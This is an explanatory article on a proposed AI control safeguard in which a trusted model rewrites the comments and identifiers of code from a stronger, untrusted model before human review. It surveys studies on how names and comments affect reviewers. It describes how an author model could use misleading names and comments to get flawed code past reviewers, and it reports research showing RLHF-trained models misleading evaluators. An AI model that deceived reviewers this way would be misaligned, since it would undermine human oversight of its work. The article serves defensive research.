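# Regenerating comments and identifiers with a trusted model before human review

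## What the proposal is and what problem it addresses

Regenerating comments and identifiers is a proposed safeguard for reviewing code written by an AI model. Before a person reviews the code, a second, trusted model replaces the comments and the names of variables and functions without changing what the code does. The reviewer then judges the code without seeing the first model's descriptions of it.

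The proposal applies to code review, in which one programmer reads another's change before it enters a shared codebase. On most projects, the change arrives as a pull request, which contains the altered files and a written description of what they are for.

The proposal involves an author model, a trusted model and a human reviewer. The author model is the stronger AI model that wrote the code. Its users have no proof that it works against them, but they cannot rule it out, so they do not fully trust it. The trusted model is a weaker AI model that the users believe does not work against them, but it can still misread code. The reviewer reads the code and decides whether to accept it. Because the trusted model would write worse code than the author model, the proposal only has it describe code that already exists.

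The problem is that much of what shapes a reader's impression of source code, including its comments and names, has no effect on how the code runs. A program can therefore pass its tests while its comments mislead readers. Often the cause is innocent, since a comment may describe what the author meant to write rather than what the author wrote. It can also be deliberate, a worry that predates AI coding. *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), a dissertation on subverted compilers, uses the term "maliciously misleading code" for source designed to look benign while opening a vulnerability. Names and comments are only one way to achieve that look. Regenerating them would not remove a trick in the logic itself, although a reviewer might find the trick easier to see once the reassuring text is gone.

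The proposal is one of a family of safeguards in which a trusted model edits or paraphrases a stronger model's output before anyone relies on it.

### What the machine executes and what only people read

In Python, the language of the examples here, a comment begins with a hash sign, and the interpreter discards it before running the code. A docstring is a description attached to a function or class. Python stores it so that help tools can display it, but it doesn't change what the function computes unless another program reads it.

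Identifiers are the names a programmer chooses for variables, parameters, functions, classes and fields. A name must be the same everywhere it is used, but its meaning doesn't affect how the program runs, so renaming `total` to `x` throughout a program doesn't change the sum it prints. Some names are harder to change because other files or outside users refer to them.

Removing the comments and identifiers leaves the numbers, operators, conditions and calls, which determine what the program does. Regeneration has to be behaviour-preserving, meaning that the program does exactly what it did before. Otherwise the reviewer would approve a different program from the one the computer runs.

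### A worked example

Suppose a web service keeps a list of sessions, each recording that some user has logged in and when that login expires. The author model submits this function to clear out the old ones:

```python
def refresh_valid_sessions(sessions, now):
    """Keep only the sessions that have not expired."""
    safe_margin = 300
    return [s for s in sessions if s.expiry + safe_margin > now]
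```

The docstring is false because the function keeps every session for five minutes after it should have ended. If a session expired at 12:00 and the function is called at 12:04, it adds 300 seconds to the expiry time and gets 12:05. Since that is later than 12:04, it keeps the session.

A reviewer could work this out from the last line alone, but the surrounding words make reviewers less likely to try. The name `safe_margin` is arguably more misleading than the docstring. Code would normally subtract a safety margin from an expiry time so that sessions end early. This code adds it, and a reader who has just seen the word "safe" may mistake the addition for a precaution.

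After regeneration the reviewer would see something like this:

```python
def refresh_valid_sessions(sessions, now):
    """Return sessions that expire in the future or that
    expired less than 300 seconds ago."""
    grace_seconds = 300
    return [s for s in sessions if s.expiry + grace_seconds > now]
```

The trusted model can produce this version without retyping the function. It can supply a new docstring and a name map, which is a table that pairs each old identifier with its new one (here only `safe_margin` with `grace_seconds`), and an ordinary program can make the substitution. Because the trusted model doesn't rewrite the comparison, it can't break it by accident. The function's own name stays the same because other files call it, so a reader may still be reassured by the word `valid`.

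The logic is the same, but the reviewer now faces an obvious question: should an expired login go on working for five minutes?

Perhaps the function should allow the extra five minutes. Services often run on several machines whose clocks disagree. If one clock runs three minutes fast, a strict comparison on that machine would throw out users who still have two minutes left, and a five-minute allowance prevents this. The author model may have added the allowance for that reason, but the reason is author-only information, which nobody can recover from the code. The new docstring accurately describes what the function does but doesn't explain why, so a reviewer who relies on it could reject a sensible precaution. The original docstring would have been wrong in either case, but regeneration would also have removed a comment about clocks if the author model had written one.

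### Four versions of the procedure

The proposal can take several forms, which differ in what the trusted model reads and in what finally reaches the reviewer.

| Version | What the trusted model reads | What the reviewer reads |
|---|---|---|
| Deletion with neutral names | Nothing; an ordinary program does the work | Code without comments, with names such as `v0` |
| Informed regeneration | The code with its original names and comments | The trusted model's names and comments |
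| Blind regeneration | The code with comments deleted and placeholders for names | The trusted model's names and comments |
| Both texts | The code with or without the original text | The trusted model's text and the author model's text |

Deletion already has a working recipe, which researchers built for another purpose. *Style, Not Self* (2026), a study of whether language models can tell which model wrote a piece of code, applied it to 3,084 solutions to short Python exercises. A program removes comments, docstrings and type annotations, renames local variables, parameters and nested functions to `v0`, `v1` and so on, and prints the result in a standard layout. The session function would come out roughly as follows:

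```python
def refresh_valid_sessions(v0, v1):
    v2 = 300
    return [v3 for v3 in v0 if v3.expiry + v2 > v1]
```

No false statement about the margin remains, and no trusted model could have added one, because none was used. But the reviewer must work out what `v2` is for, which is quick in a function of this size and takes much longer in a file with forty such names. Even this mechanical step had bugs at first, as early versions of the program in *Style, Not Self* missed some names and broke imports inside functions.

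Informed regeneration gives the trusted model the most information. The model can detect that the docstring and the comparison disagree, and it can preserve a remark about clocks. But it can also rely on the docstring and repeat its error in different words. That would be worse than no regeneration, since the reviewer would then get the claim from a source they trust. The remark about clocks raises the same problem, because the trusted model cannot check it and can only pass it on.

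Blind regeneration closes that route. The trusted model receives little more than the neutral version above and must infer the purpose of `v2` from its use. *SPLASH* (2026), a method in which an auditor model looks for security flaws in generated code, is based on similar reasoning. It blanks all comments before the auditor reads the program, because a comment about preventing an attack would give the auditor a conclusion it should reach from the code. The blanking keeps every line break, so line numbers still match the original. A human reviewer would also need matching line numbers, or an objection to line 40 would point to the wrong place in the author model's file.

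Showing both texts lets the reviewer read the author model's reasons and alerts them to disagreements between the two versions. For example, a reviewer can see that "have not expired" contradicts "expired less than 300 seconds ago" without reading any code. But showing both also exposes the reviewer to the original wording again, so the order of presentation probably matters. The reviewer could form a view on the regenerated version before opening the original. *Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes a similar order for scientific peer review, with the code coming before the author's account of it.

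With any version that rewrites text, the team must also choose which file to merge into the codebase. Merging the author model's file leaves the misleading docstring in place for the next maintainer to read, while merging the regenerated file makes the trusted model's mistakes part of the permanent documentation.

### The text around the code

Cleaning the source file is not enough if the reviewer reads the same description elsewhere. Suppose the pull request for the session function is titled "Drop expired sessions". The commit message, the short note that stays with the change in the project's history, repeats the phrase. A test named `test_expired_session_is_removed` passes because its session expired an hour ago, and an hour is longer than five minutes. When the function runs, the service logs "removed all expired sessions". A reviewer who has read these four pieces of text will already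 be partly convinced that the function removes expired sessions before they read the regenerated docstring.

A full version of the procedure has to cover pull request descriptions, commit messages, test names and log strings. The first two are plain prose, which the trusted model can rewrite or a tool can hide. The model can rename tests as it does other identifiers, but some test tools find tests by their names. Log strings are harder to rewrite because changing them changes the program's output. *Style, Not Self* leaves all text in quotation marks alone, so error messages remain intact. A review tool could mask such strings on the reviewer's screen without changing the file.

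Usernames, commit history, file paths and dataset addresses are smaller leaks. *Review the Code, Not the Story* lists them as places that can reveal an author's identity, and any of them could also carry a claim about the code. The same protocol treats all submitted text as potentially hostile, since people have hidden instructions to AI reviewers inside manuscripts. That precaution matters for informed regeneration because the trusted model reads the author model's comments, which could contain such instructions.

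### Why human review still matters in 2026

All this assumes that a person still reads the code, which the number of changes submitted by coding agents gives reason to doubt. These agents, AI systems that can carry out a programming task from instruction to finished change, started more than 40% of the pull requests on GitHub in September 2026, up from 17% in March. Rojas (2026) adds in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* that the figure counts pull requests, not lines of code, and that GitHub considers it a minimum because it can count only the agents it detects. About 87% of these pull requests change several files, compared with 79% of the others. According to @IT's *「Pythonは今年も2位」 いま人とAIが“最も使える”言語とは* (2026), a Japanese summary of the same GitHub data, developers merged 90% of pull requests with agent involvement within two weeks in September, compared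 with about 86% of the rest. In February, pull requests with agent involvement had been less likely than the rest to be merged within two weeks.

Companies give higher figures for their own code. Google says AI writes 75% of its new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it (The Decoder, *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*). Anthropic's finance chief has claimed "90%-plus". Thubron's *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written by AI* compares this with Microsoft's 20 to 30% and warns that some of these numbers refer to new code, others to shipped code or to work that AI only assisted. In a survey by the code-analysis company Sonar, 1,149 technology professionals estimated that AI had generated or significantly assisted 42% of the code they contributed in 2025. EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026)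 cites that survey and notes that nobody has measured the industry-wide share.

People review most agent-written code, though the evidence on how closely they read it is mixed. Agarwal, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World*, traced public GitHub projects over time and found that the share of merged agent-written pull requests with no human review was over 50% in mid-2025. By early 2026 it had fallen towards the rate for human-written ones, which held steady at about 14%. But in 40.1% of cases the only person who looked at an agent's pull request was the developer who had started the agent, compared with 21.5% for the equivalent situation with human authors. Whether agent code gets more or less independent review than human code therefore depends on whether that developer counts as an independent reviewer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from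 Automated AI Research* (2026) suggests that reviewers are paying less attention. In open-source AI research repositories, human comments per thousand lines fell for every kind of pull request. Review was also rarer where signs of AI automation were stronger, although the gap in review rates between AI and non-AI changes disappeared once the analysis weighted by contributor.

Some companies want to drop human review altogether. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) quotes the firm StrongDM's instruction to its agents that humans must not review code. It contrasts this with guidelines from the security organisation OWASP and the Debian operating system project, which both require human review of every pull request. The proposal has little to offer a team that has dropped human review, but for other teams it matters what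 human reviewers contribute. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations across 300 open-source projects and found that over 95% of AI reviewers' comments dealt with code improvements or defects, while human reviewers also commented on understanding, testing and knowledge transfer. Human reviewers had 11.8% more rounds of exchange on AI-generated code than on human-written code.

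Human reviewers are also focusing more on questions that are hard to answer from the code. Newman and colleagues surveyed developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of the 322 who answered the questions on how their reviewing had changed, 71% agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 14% disagreed. Names, comments and descriptions convey intent, so a reviewer who cares more about intent relies more on the author's words. That reviewer's work therefore suffers more if those words are false or are removed.

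*Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest look at how reviewers treat AI authorship. It reports a survey of 239 practitioners from 31 countries, who answered matched questions about human-authored and AI-authored pull requests. Initial trust in the AI-authored ones was lower for 64.9% of respondents and higher for 10.9%. The evidence they required for approval changed more. For AI-authored changes, 55.2% considered their own reasoning through the critical cases sufficient, against 28.5% for human-authored ones, while reliance on test coverage dropped from 41.0% to 23.8%. If time ran out while part of a change remained uncertain, 43.9% would block the AI-authored version and 19.4% the human-authored one. Respondents also ranked reading the description to understand intent lower as a use of review time when the change was AI-authored. Among the 158 who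 found AI-authored changes harder to approve, 25 complained of weak or misleading support, including tests, comments and descriptions, and one wrote, "I don't trust LLM-generated evidence, only code."

That respondent is asking for something very like regeneration, and this evidence suggests that many reviewers already try to discount the author's account. They can choose to skip a docstring, but they can't reason through the session function's critical cases without reading `safe_margin`, because that name is in the comparison they need to check.

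The same survey also provides evidence against the proposal. The most common difficulty, raised by 64 of those 158 respondents, was missing project context, such as business rules, past decisions, and constraints that nobody wrote down. Another 47 mentioned unclear intent. Regeneration supplies neither the context nor the intent, and most versions of the proposal remove any explanation the author model wrote.

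These are also self-reports. Rahman and colleagues describe an experiment in which Singh and colleagues showed 385 developers code revisions labeled either human or AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on what the developers accepted, but greater complexity led them to accept more incorrect revisions. If that result holds more widely, stated distrust of AI authors may protect a codebase less than the survey suggests, which would strengthen the case for changing what reviewers see.

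### Whether anyone has tested it

As of late November 2026, no published study appears to have tested the whole procedure. *SPLASH* comes closest, but it writes no new comments and uses a model, not a human, as the reader. *Style, Not Self* strips names and comments from code and has language models judge which model wrote it. *Review the Code, Not the Story* is a protocol for a different field and has not yet been tested.

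A direct test would not be hard to design. Reviewers would receive the same set of changes, some flawed and some sound, with the author model's comments and identifiers, with regenerated ones, or with neutral names. The main result would be the catch rate, the share of flawed changes that reviewers detect. The experiment would also have to measure how often they reject sound changes, because a team that never merges a clock allowance avoids the flawed ones but loses the sound ones too. Until someone runs that experiment, the case for the proposal rests on studies of its parts.

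## How much names and comments help a reader understand code

Regeneration replaces names and comments that reviewers use, so how much reviewers lose depends on how much that text was helping them. Since the 1970s, researchers have measured this help by giving programmers versions of the same code with different names or comments and comparing how quickly and how well they work. The experiments below give a rough idea of what a reader loses when good names become neutral ones, and of what happens when the original names were bad, though none of them used a model to rewrite another model's text.

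### Two ways of reading code

In top-down reading, a programmer guesses what the code is for, often from a name, and then looks for confirmation. Someone who sees `refresh_valid_sessions` expects a comparison between an expiry time and the current time, finds one in the last line, and may look no further. Researchers call a cue like this name a beacon.

In bottom-up reading, the programmer works out what each statement does and infers the code's purpose from that. A bottom-up reader of the session function would do the addition in its last line and discover the five extra minutes.

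Reading code top-down takes less effort than reading it bottom-up. *The Effect of Code Obfuscation on Human Program Comprehension* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes brain-imaging research by Siegmund and colleagues in which programmers predicted a program's output. The programmers' brain activation was lower when the code contained meaningful cues than when they had to read it bottom-up. But top-down reading depends on the cues being right.

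Regeneration can weaken a top-down reader's starting guess. If the trusted model chooses a vague name, the guess will be vague too, and neutral names such as `v0` give the reader almost nothing to guess from. A bottom-up reader depends less on guesses but still needs labels for the things they are keeping track of. In *Shorter Identifier Names Take Longer to Comprehend*, Hofmeister, Siegmund and Holt give the example of a function that takes six numbers. With `drawCell(a, b, c, d, e, f)` the reader has six separate things to remember, but with `drawCell(x, y, size, r, g, b)` they can group them into a point, a size and a colour. This grouping matters because people can probably hold only three to five items in working memory.

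Names can also expose a mistake by clashing with the logic. Another example from Hofmeister and colleagues is a login check, which ends like this with meaningful names and with single letters:

```python
return username == user and password == user
return u == u1 and p == u1
```

The code compares the password with the stored username. That looks wrong immediately in the first line, but in the second the reader has to go back and find out what `u1` holds. The names record what the programmer meant, so the reader notices that the logic does something else.

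Blind regeneration could remove that clash, because the trusted model would infer the names from logic that includes the bug. It might call the second input `confirmed_username`, which would make the line look correct.

### What readers lose when names become meaningless

Hofmeister and colleagues gave 72 professional C# developers six 15-line functions, each with one error. Each developer saw some functions with full words as names, some with three-letter abbreviations and some with single letters. Three functions had semantic defects, meaning the code ran but did the wrong thing. For example, a function meant to join two lists wrote the second list into the wrong positions. The other three had syntax errors, such as a missing bracket.

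The developers found semantic defects 19% faster when identifiers were words than when they were letters or abbreviations. The median time was 84 seconds with words and 100 seconds with letters. Abbreviations were no better than letters. Naming had no significant effect on finding syntax errors, which suggests that words helped people understand the code, not just read it.

The developers looked for defects, much as a reviewer does, but they knew that every function contained an error, so the experiment didn't test an important part of a reviewer's job, which is deciding whether there is an error at all. Hofmeister and colleagues also excluded anyone who failed to find a defect after three attempts, so their result is about speed and provides little evidence about the catch rate.

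Every version also began with an accurate comment explaining the function's purpose and what each variable meant, so the developers who saw single-letter names could look up their meanings. Neutral names with no comments, as in the deletion version of the proposal, would probably slow reviewers down more.

*Descriptive Compound Identifier Names Improve Source Code Comprehension* (Schankin, Berger and colleagues, 2018) tested a subtler difference, between short names that are real words and longer, more informative ones. The 88 participants, students and developers with a median age of 23, searched for defects in 27-line Java classes. One version of a class had a method called `lowercase` with a parameter called `input`, and the other version called them `lowercaseFirstLetter` and `notConverted`. Participants found the defect about 14% faster with the longer names, but the effect was small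 and barely statistically significant (p = 0.048). They made about as many failed attempts with either kind of name.

The benefit appeared mainly among people with at least seven years of programming experience, whose average time fell from 208 to 160 seconds. For the less experienced half, it fell from 238 to 226 seconds, which could easily be chance. Schankin and colleagues warn that their analysis can't establish that the two groups really differ. They suggest that good names help experienced programmers more because those programmers have more knowledge for the names to bring to mind. If so, a vague name from the trusted model would hinder an experienced reviewer more than a beginner.

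Other experiments found less benefit from descriptive names. In *Meaningful Identifier Names*, Beniamini, Gingichashvili and colleagues asked 56 students to modify two real functions and found no significant loss when some of the variables had single-letter names. This may be partly because programmers attach conventional meanings to some letters, such as `i` for a loop counter. A placeholder such as `v7` has no conventional meaning.

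Beniamini and colleagues also summarise two earlier experiments. Lawrie and colleagues tested twelve functions and found that readers understood code better overall with longer names, but the difference was significant for only three of the functions. Scanniello and Risi had students find and fix faults, and abbreviated names did not hurt their performance. This second experiment comes closest to measuring a catch rate, although an abbreviation such as `len` still gives the reader more information than a placeholder would.

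Some of this disagreement may come from how hard the code was. In *Does Code Structure Affect Comprehension?*, Cates, Yunik and Feitelson (2021) showed 113 people six short mathematical functions, all called `foo`, and asked for a better name for each. One version of each function did the calculation in a compound expression. The others split it into steps and stored the results in variables with either meaningless names such as `tmp1` or meaningful ones such as `mean`. People did significantly better with meaningful names than with the compound expression on only one function, a test for right-angled triangles, which was also the hardest to understand. On most of the others, the version made little difference.

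These experiments are reasonable evidence that good names save time, particularly when the code is hard, but much weaker evidence that good names change whether the reader eventually gets the right answer. A reviewer slowed by poor names might still miss more defects if they stop after a fixed time, but neither Hofmeister and colleagues nor Schankin and colleagues tested that.

### When the original names are bad

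Most of those comparisons start with names that researchers chose to be good. *Effects of Variable Names on Comprehension*, by Avidan and Feitelson, instead used the existing names in six methods (functions that belong to a class) from popular Java libraries. Nine professional developers tried to explain what the methods did without seeing comments or the methods' own names.

For each method, some developers saw the original variable names from the start, while others began with single letters. Once those developers had given an answer, or after ten minutes, the experimenter revealed the real names in two stages, in random order. One stage showed the parameters, which are the inputs listed at the top of a method, and the other showed the local variables, which the method creates for its own use.

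The original names helped a great deal in three of the methods. Developers who had them took 2 to 7 minutes to understand `indexOfAny`, which finds where any of several strings first appears. Developers without them took 12.5 to 22 minutes.

The `reverse` method shows how a name can draw attention to a detail. It reverses part of a list up to, but not including, an end position, and the code subtracts 1 to leave that position out. Everyone who started with single-letter names missed the meaning of the subtraction until they saw the parameter name `endIndexExclusive`. Off-by-one errors are a common kind of bug, so removing a name like that could deprive a reviewer of a useful warning.

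In the other three methods Avidan and Feitelson found no significant advantage for the original names, which were vague or misleading:

- `repeat` copies a piece of text several times. It used the vague names `count`, `size` and `len`. Developers who saw them were somewhat faster, but the difference was not significant.
- `replaceChars` swaps individual characters, so that every "a" might become "x" and every "b" might become "y". Its parameters are `searchChars` and `replaceChars`. Three of the four developers who saw these names from the start assumed that the method replaced one whole string with another, and two of them never changed their minds. Everyone who began with single letters got it right.
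- `abbreviateMiddle` shortens text by cutting out the middle. It stores a number under the name `targetSting`, a misspelling of "target string". One developer who saw the original names gave up after 21 minutes and another gave a wrong answer. Those who began with letters took about as long and were all correct.

Avidan and Feitelson conclude that misleading names are worse than meaningless ones, but their evidence is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only a handful of people read each version, and the researchers ran no statistical test on `replaceChars` because half the answers in one group were wrong. The successful developers also had meaningless names only at first, and saw the same misleading names as everyone else after they had studied the logic.

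The result may therefore depend partly on the order of reading, which would support showing reviewers the regenerated version before the original.

The researchers did not choose these methods for their bad names, which they noticed only after the experiment had started. If names this bad are common in well-known libraries, the original names in a pull request are not always worth keeping, even when nobody meant to mislead.

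### Predicting the output of renamed code

Nguyen and colleagues compared original, uninformative and misleading names. Fifty computer science undergraduates each answered 12 questions within 75 minutes. Each question showed a Python or JavaScript function of fewer than 15 lines, with an input, and asked what the function would return. Some students saw the original variable names and others saw uninformative ones such as `var_bc5a`. For the misleading version, the researchers drew names at random from other code, using names from a single subject area within each function. For example, they renamed a function that calculates a number sequence to `smoothArea`.

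Students were right 40.46% of the time with the original names. Accuracy was 1.78 percentage points lower with uninformative names and 2.44 points lower with misleading ones. Average answer times rose from 140 seconds to about 200. Scrambling the order in which the code's steps appeared, without changing the names, lowered accuracy by 6.31 points, so on average the students depended more on structure than on names.

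The averages conceal opposite results in the two languages:

| Names shown | Python, correct answers | JavaScript, correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 24 of 64 (37.5%) | 29 of 67 (43.3%) |
| Uninformative | 31 of 59 (52.5%) | 10 of 47 (21.3%) |
| Misleading | 30 of 60 (50.0%) | 16 of 61 (26.2%) |

Uninformative names halved students' accuracy in JavaScript, but removing the original names raised it in Python. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the original Python names led students to wrong assumptions, but say more testing is needed to confirm which differences are reliable. The study used only ten functions in each language, so a few unusual ones could have had a large effect.

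The experiment can't show whether misleading names are worse than uninformative ones. The overall gap between them is 0.66 percentage points, which is less than one answer in each group. The gap also depends on the mix of languages, because Python, where students did better, made up a larger share of the answers for uninformative names. Giving the two languages equal weight reverses the order, with 36.9% correct for uninformative names and 38.1% for misleading ones.

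With most versions of the code, students who answered correctly tended to be quicker than those who answered incorrectly, but with misleading names they tended to be slower. Nguyen and colleagues think that quick readers trusted the names while slower ones traced the logic.

Random names may also have been easy to distrust, since many of them would have clashed with the code around them. A name chosen to deceive would fit much better. `safe_margin` is nearly right, so it is more like `searchChars` than `smoothArea`.

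There are several reasons not to apply these percentages to professional code review, the most important being that the tasks differ. A student predicting an output only needs to work out what the code does, while a reviewer also has to consider what it should do. A student could score full marks by correctly predicting that the session function keeps a login that expired four minutes ago, without noticing that this is a defect a reviewer would need to catch.

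The size of the code also matters. A student can trace 15 lines by hand, but a reviewer facing a change that covers many files has to choose where to look closely, and names help guide that choice. The experiment may therefore understate both how much good names help and how much misleading ones hurt.

The students also had little experience. Sixteen of the 50 had none with JavaScript and 14 had none with Python, and only 36.5% of all answers were correct. The effect of names is hard to detect when people are struggling to read the language. Professionals might gain more from good names, as the results of Schankin and colleagues suggest, but they might also be more suspicious of bad ones. The most experienced students did relatively well with misleading names, though those groups were small.

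### Whether comments help

The evidence on comments is more contradictory. *Commenting Source Code* (Nielebock, Krolikowski and colleagues) reports one of the largest experiments, with 277 participants, 227 of whom the researchers classed as professionals. The participants used, repaired or extended pieces of Java code between 7 and 27 lines long. Each piece came in three versions: without comments, with comments on individual statements, or with a description of the whole method or class at the top. The names were deliberately uninformative, such as `foo` and `string1`, so they conveyed little that could make the comments redundant.

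Nielebock and colleagues found that comments made almost no difference to how correctly or quickly people completed programming tasks. Of their 18 tests for an effect on correctness and 17 for an effect on time, one of each was significant. Professionals solved one task more often without comments than with comments on individual statements, and novices took longer over another when it had a description at the top. With 35 tests, one or two significant results would be likely even if comments had no effect.

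Most participants expected comments to save a little time or make no difference, a more favorable view than their results justified. But 12 of the professionals said they mistrusted comments, and 13 said names mattered more.

Nielebock and colleagues also reviewed ten earlier experiments, published between 1978 and 2016, which had conflicting results. Some of the conflicts involve the layout of the code. In 1981 Woodfield and colleagues found that comments helped students with code divided into modules but not with code in a single block, but in 1988 Tenny found a benefit for code in a single block. In Norcio's experiments comments helped only when the code had no indentation. Perhaps comments help when something else makes the code hard to follow, although the result for modular code doesn't fit that well.

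Experience may explain more. Eight of the ten earlier experiments tested only students, and most of those found that comments helped somewhat. The other two included professionals, who gained nothing measurable from comments. In one of these, by Salviulo and Scanniello, comments helped the novices, while the professionals tended to ignore them. The two experiments included only 48 professionals in total, but the result was the same for the much larger group in *Commenting Source Code*.

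The apparent benefit of comments also depends on how a study measures it. Börstler and Paech had 104 students rate the readability of code and fill in missing parts of it. The students rated code with good comments as the most readable, but comments had no significant effect on how well they filled in the missing parts.

For short functions, then, removing comments that describe the code probably won't slow an experienced reviewer much or make the code much harder to understand. This doesn't extend to all comments, because a reader can work out most of what a description of a 20-line function would tell them, but not an outside fact such as that the servers' clocks disagree. *Commenting Source Code* tested comments about what methods and statements were for. It didn't test comments that state outside facts, or changes so large that a reviewer needs comments to find their way around. Separately,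 comments can make a reviewer more willing to accept a change without helping them understand it.

### Which names matter most

The evidence supports ranking good names above meaningless ones, and meaningless names above misleading ones, but it is not equally strong for both comparisons. Several experiments show that people understand code faster with good names than with meaningless ones. The speed advantage in finding defects was 14% to 19% in short pieces of code and much larger in some library methods. It is less clear that good names lead to more correct answers.

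The lower step depends mainly on two methods in the experiment by Avidan and Feitelson. A believable but wrong name plausibly does more harm than a meaningless one like `v2`, because a reader who sees `v2` knows that they don't know what it means. But Nguyen and colleagues found no clear difference, and neither experiment used deliberately deceptive names.

If the trusted model chooses accurate names, the reviewer should understand the code almost as well as with good original names, and could understand it much better than with misleading ones. If the model can't determine what a variable is for, a neutral name is probably safer than a guess. How often a weaker model would choose accurate names is a separate question.

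Parameter names seem to matter more than local variable names. Developers in Avidan and Feitelson's study judged the parameter names more useful in 79% of cases. With `reverse`, all six who began with single-letter names reached the right answer only after seeing the parameter names, even if they had seen the local names first. A reader can often work out what a local variable means from the line that calculates it, but a parameter's value comes from outside the function, so its name may be the only clue to what it represents. This fits the small differences that Cates and colleagues found when they changed only the names of local variables.

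Parameters and local variables often share words, so the division isn't strict. In `substringsBetween`, which finds text between an opening and a closing marker, the parameters are `open` and `close`, and two of the local variables are `openLen` and `closeLen`. Developers understood the method after seeing either pair. A misleading word in a parameter can carry over into local names in the same way, so a name map that corrects the parameter also has to correct those local names.

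The function's own name may matter more than either, but these experiments did not measure its effect separately. Avidan and Feitelson hid it so that readers would have to study the code, as did Cates and colleagues. Hofmeister and colleagues changed it together with all the other names. In the session example, it is also the name that regeneration leaves in place.

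## How names and comments can mislead or persuade a reviewer

Names and comments can affect whether a reviewer accepts a change even when they don't alter the reviewer's understanding of the code. For example, they can make the change look careful or already checked. The evidence on this, mostly from experiments published in 2025 and 2026, is more limited than the evidence on comprehension.

### False statements, distractions and assurances

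Any of these comments could appear above the session function, and any of them could make a reviewer less likely to notice the five extra minutes:

```python
# Removes every session as soon as it expires.
# Also works when the list of sessions is empty.
# Approved by the security team.
```

The comment about expiry misdescribes the code. A reviewer who believes the comment has little reason to read the comparison, though one who does read the comparison can see that the comment is wrong.

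The comment about the empty list is true but distracting. It points the reviewer to a case that works, and a reviewer who is short of time may check that case and move on.

The comment about the security team is an assurance rather than a description of what the function does, so the reviewer can't confirm or refute it from the code. If true, it is author-only information that the reviewer would want, but the only way to check it is to ask the security team.

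Names can have the same effects. `safe_margin` misrepresents the addition and reassures the reader. The variable name `verified_token` suggests that earlier code checked the token. A reviewer can't skip this name as they could a comment, because it is part of the logic.

Regeneration would deal with false statements and assurances more easily than with distractions. The trusted model can compare a false statement with the code, and the team can instruct it to remove all assurances or list them for someone to confirm. A distraction contains no error to correct. To detect the problem with the comment about empty lists, the trusted model would have to identify the expiry margin as more important. Blind regeneration removes all three comments, but the trusted model then has to choose what to mention and may choose badly.

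### Misleading people without intending to

An author model can produce misleading text without aiming to deceive. Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, the developers build an automatic score that imitates those ratings, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. If people tend to approve of confident answers, the training favours them whether or not they are correct.

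*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens under ordinary training. In one experiment, people read a question about a long passage, two possible answers, and a model's argument for one of them. They had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They accepted 41.0% of the model's wrong answers before it was trained on a score that imitated human judgments, and 65.1% afterward, although its accuracy had barely improved. The trained model had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write consistent arguments for false conclusions.

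In the other experiment, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own test cases. Training the model raised the share of programs they approved by 14.3 percentage points, again with little change in how many were correct. The share of wrong judgments rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

Comments played no part in that second result. Wen and colleagues noticed that people usually checked a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem. It learned to write programs that passed simple tests but failed harder ones. Those programs were also less readable and contained fewer of the mistakes that people commonly look for. Regenerating the comments and identifiers would leave the faulty logic in place.

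Wen and colleagues also tried to detect the misleading answers with a probe, a tool that checks a model's internal activity for telltale patterns. It had worked almost perfectly on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. Here it did no better than chance, so a team can't assume that a method for catching deliberate sabotage will also catch misleading answers like these.

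These models were small, with about seven billion parameters, and the effects may be larger or smaller in current models. But the experiments show that training for approval can produce misleading output without anyone intending it. The more recent experiments below study readers, mostly by changing the text that accompanies code and measuring how programmers respond.

### Comments and the adoption of AI-written code

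Li, Treude and Turel (2025), in *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?*, tested whether comments make programmers use more of an AI model's code. Their 173 participants, recruited online, each tried to solve a JavaScript problem alone. They then saw ChatGPT's solution, with or without comments, and could use as much of it as they liked to revise their own. Li and colleagues measured adoption by how closely the final code resembled the AI solution, ignoring any copied comments.

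Participants who saw comments adopted more of the AI code (p = 0.027), and the effect did not depend measurably on expertise. Participants' stated fear or acceptance of AI code generators also did not predict how much of the code they adopted, which is another reason to be careful with surveys that ask reviewers how much they trust AI.

The effect was probably modest. Going by the statistics Li and colleagues report, the presence of comments, expertise and their interaction together explained less than 5% of the variation in adoption. The finding on expertise is also limited because the experiment included few people like the senior engineers who review important changes. Half the participants had three years of programming experience or less, and fewer than half were IT professionals.

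Li and colleagues had confirmed that every AI solution passed all the tests for its problem, so participants in this experiment were not wrong to adopt more of the code. If anyone made a mistake, it was the participants who ignored a correct solution shown without comments.

Comments may have produced this result by helping people understand the solution and recognise that it was right, or by making the code look better without improving anyone's judgment of it. Li and colleagues suggest that understanding explains the effect for novices, while experts may treat comments as a sign of quality. They also cite research by Börstler and Paech in which comments made code seem more readable whether the comments were good or bad.

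Both explanations predict that programmers will adopt more code when it is correct, but their predictions differ when it is incorrect. A programmer who understood the code better should then adopt less of it, while one who was merely impressed should adopt more. Li and colleagues propose an experiment with faulty AI code as future work. Until someone runs it, their result shows that comments influence what programmers do with AI code, but not that comments lead them to make mistakes.

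### Incomplete comments and misplaced confidence

*Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 86 Python programmers, about two-thirds of them professionals, could tell correct AI-written assertions from incorrect ones. An assertion is a line of code that stops the program with an error if a condition doesn't hold. For example, `assert total >= 0` stops the program if `total` is negative. Participants saw a series of short functions, each with an assertion about its result, and decided whether the assertion was correct for that function.

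They accepted 74% of the correct assertions and 51% of the incorrect ones, so they did somewhat better than guessing overall but leaned heavily towards acceptance. Their confidence was about 4 on a scale from 0 to 5, regardless of whether the assertion was correct or whether they had judged it correctly.

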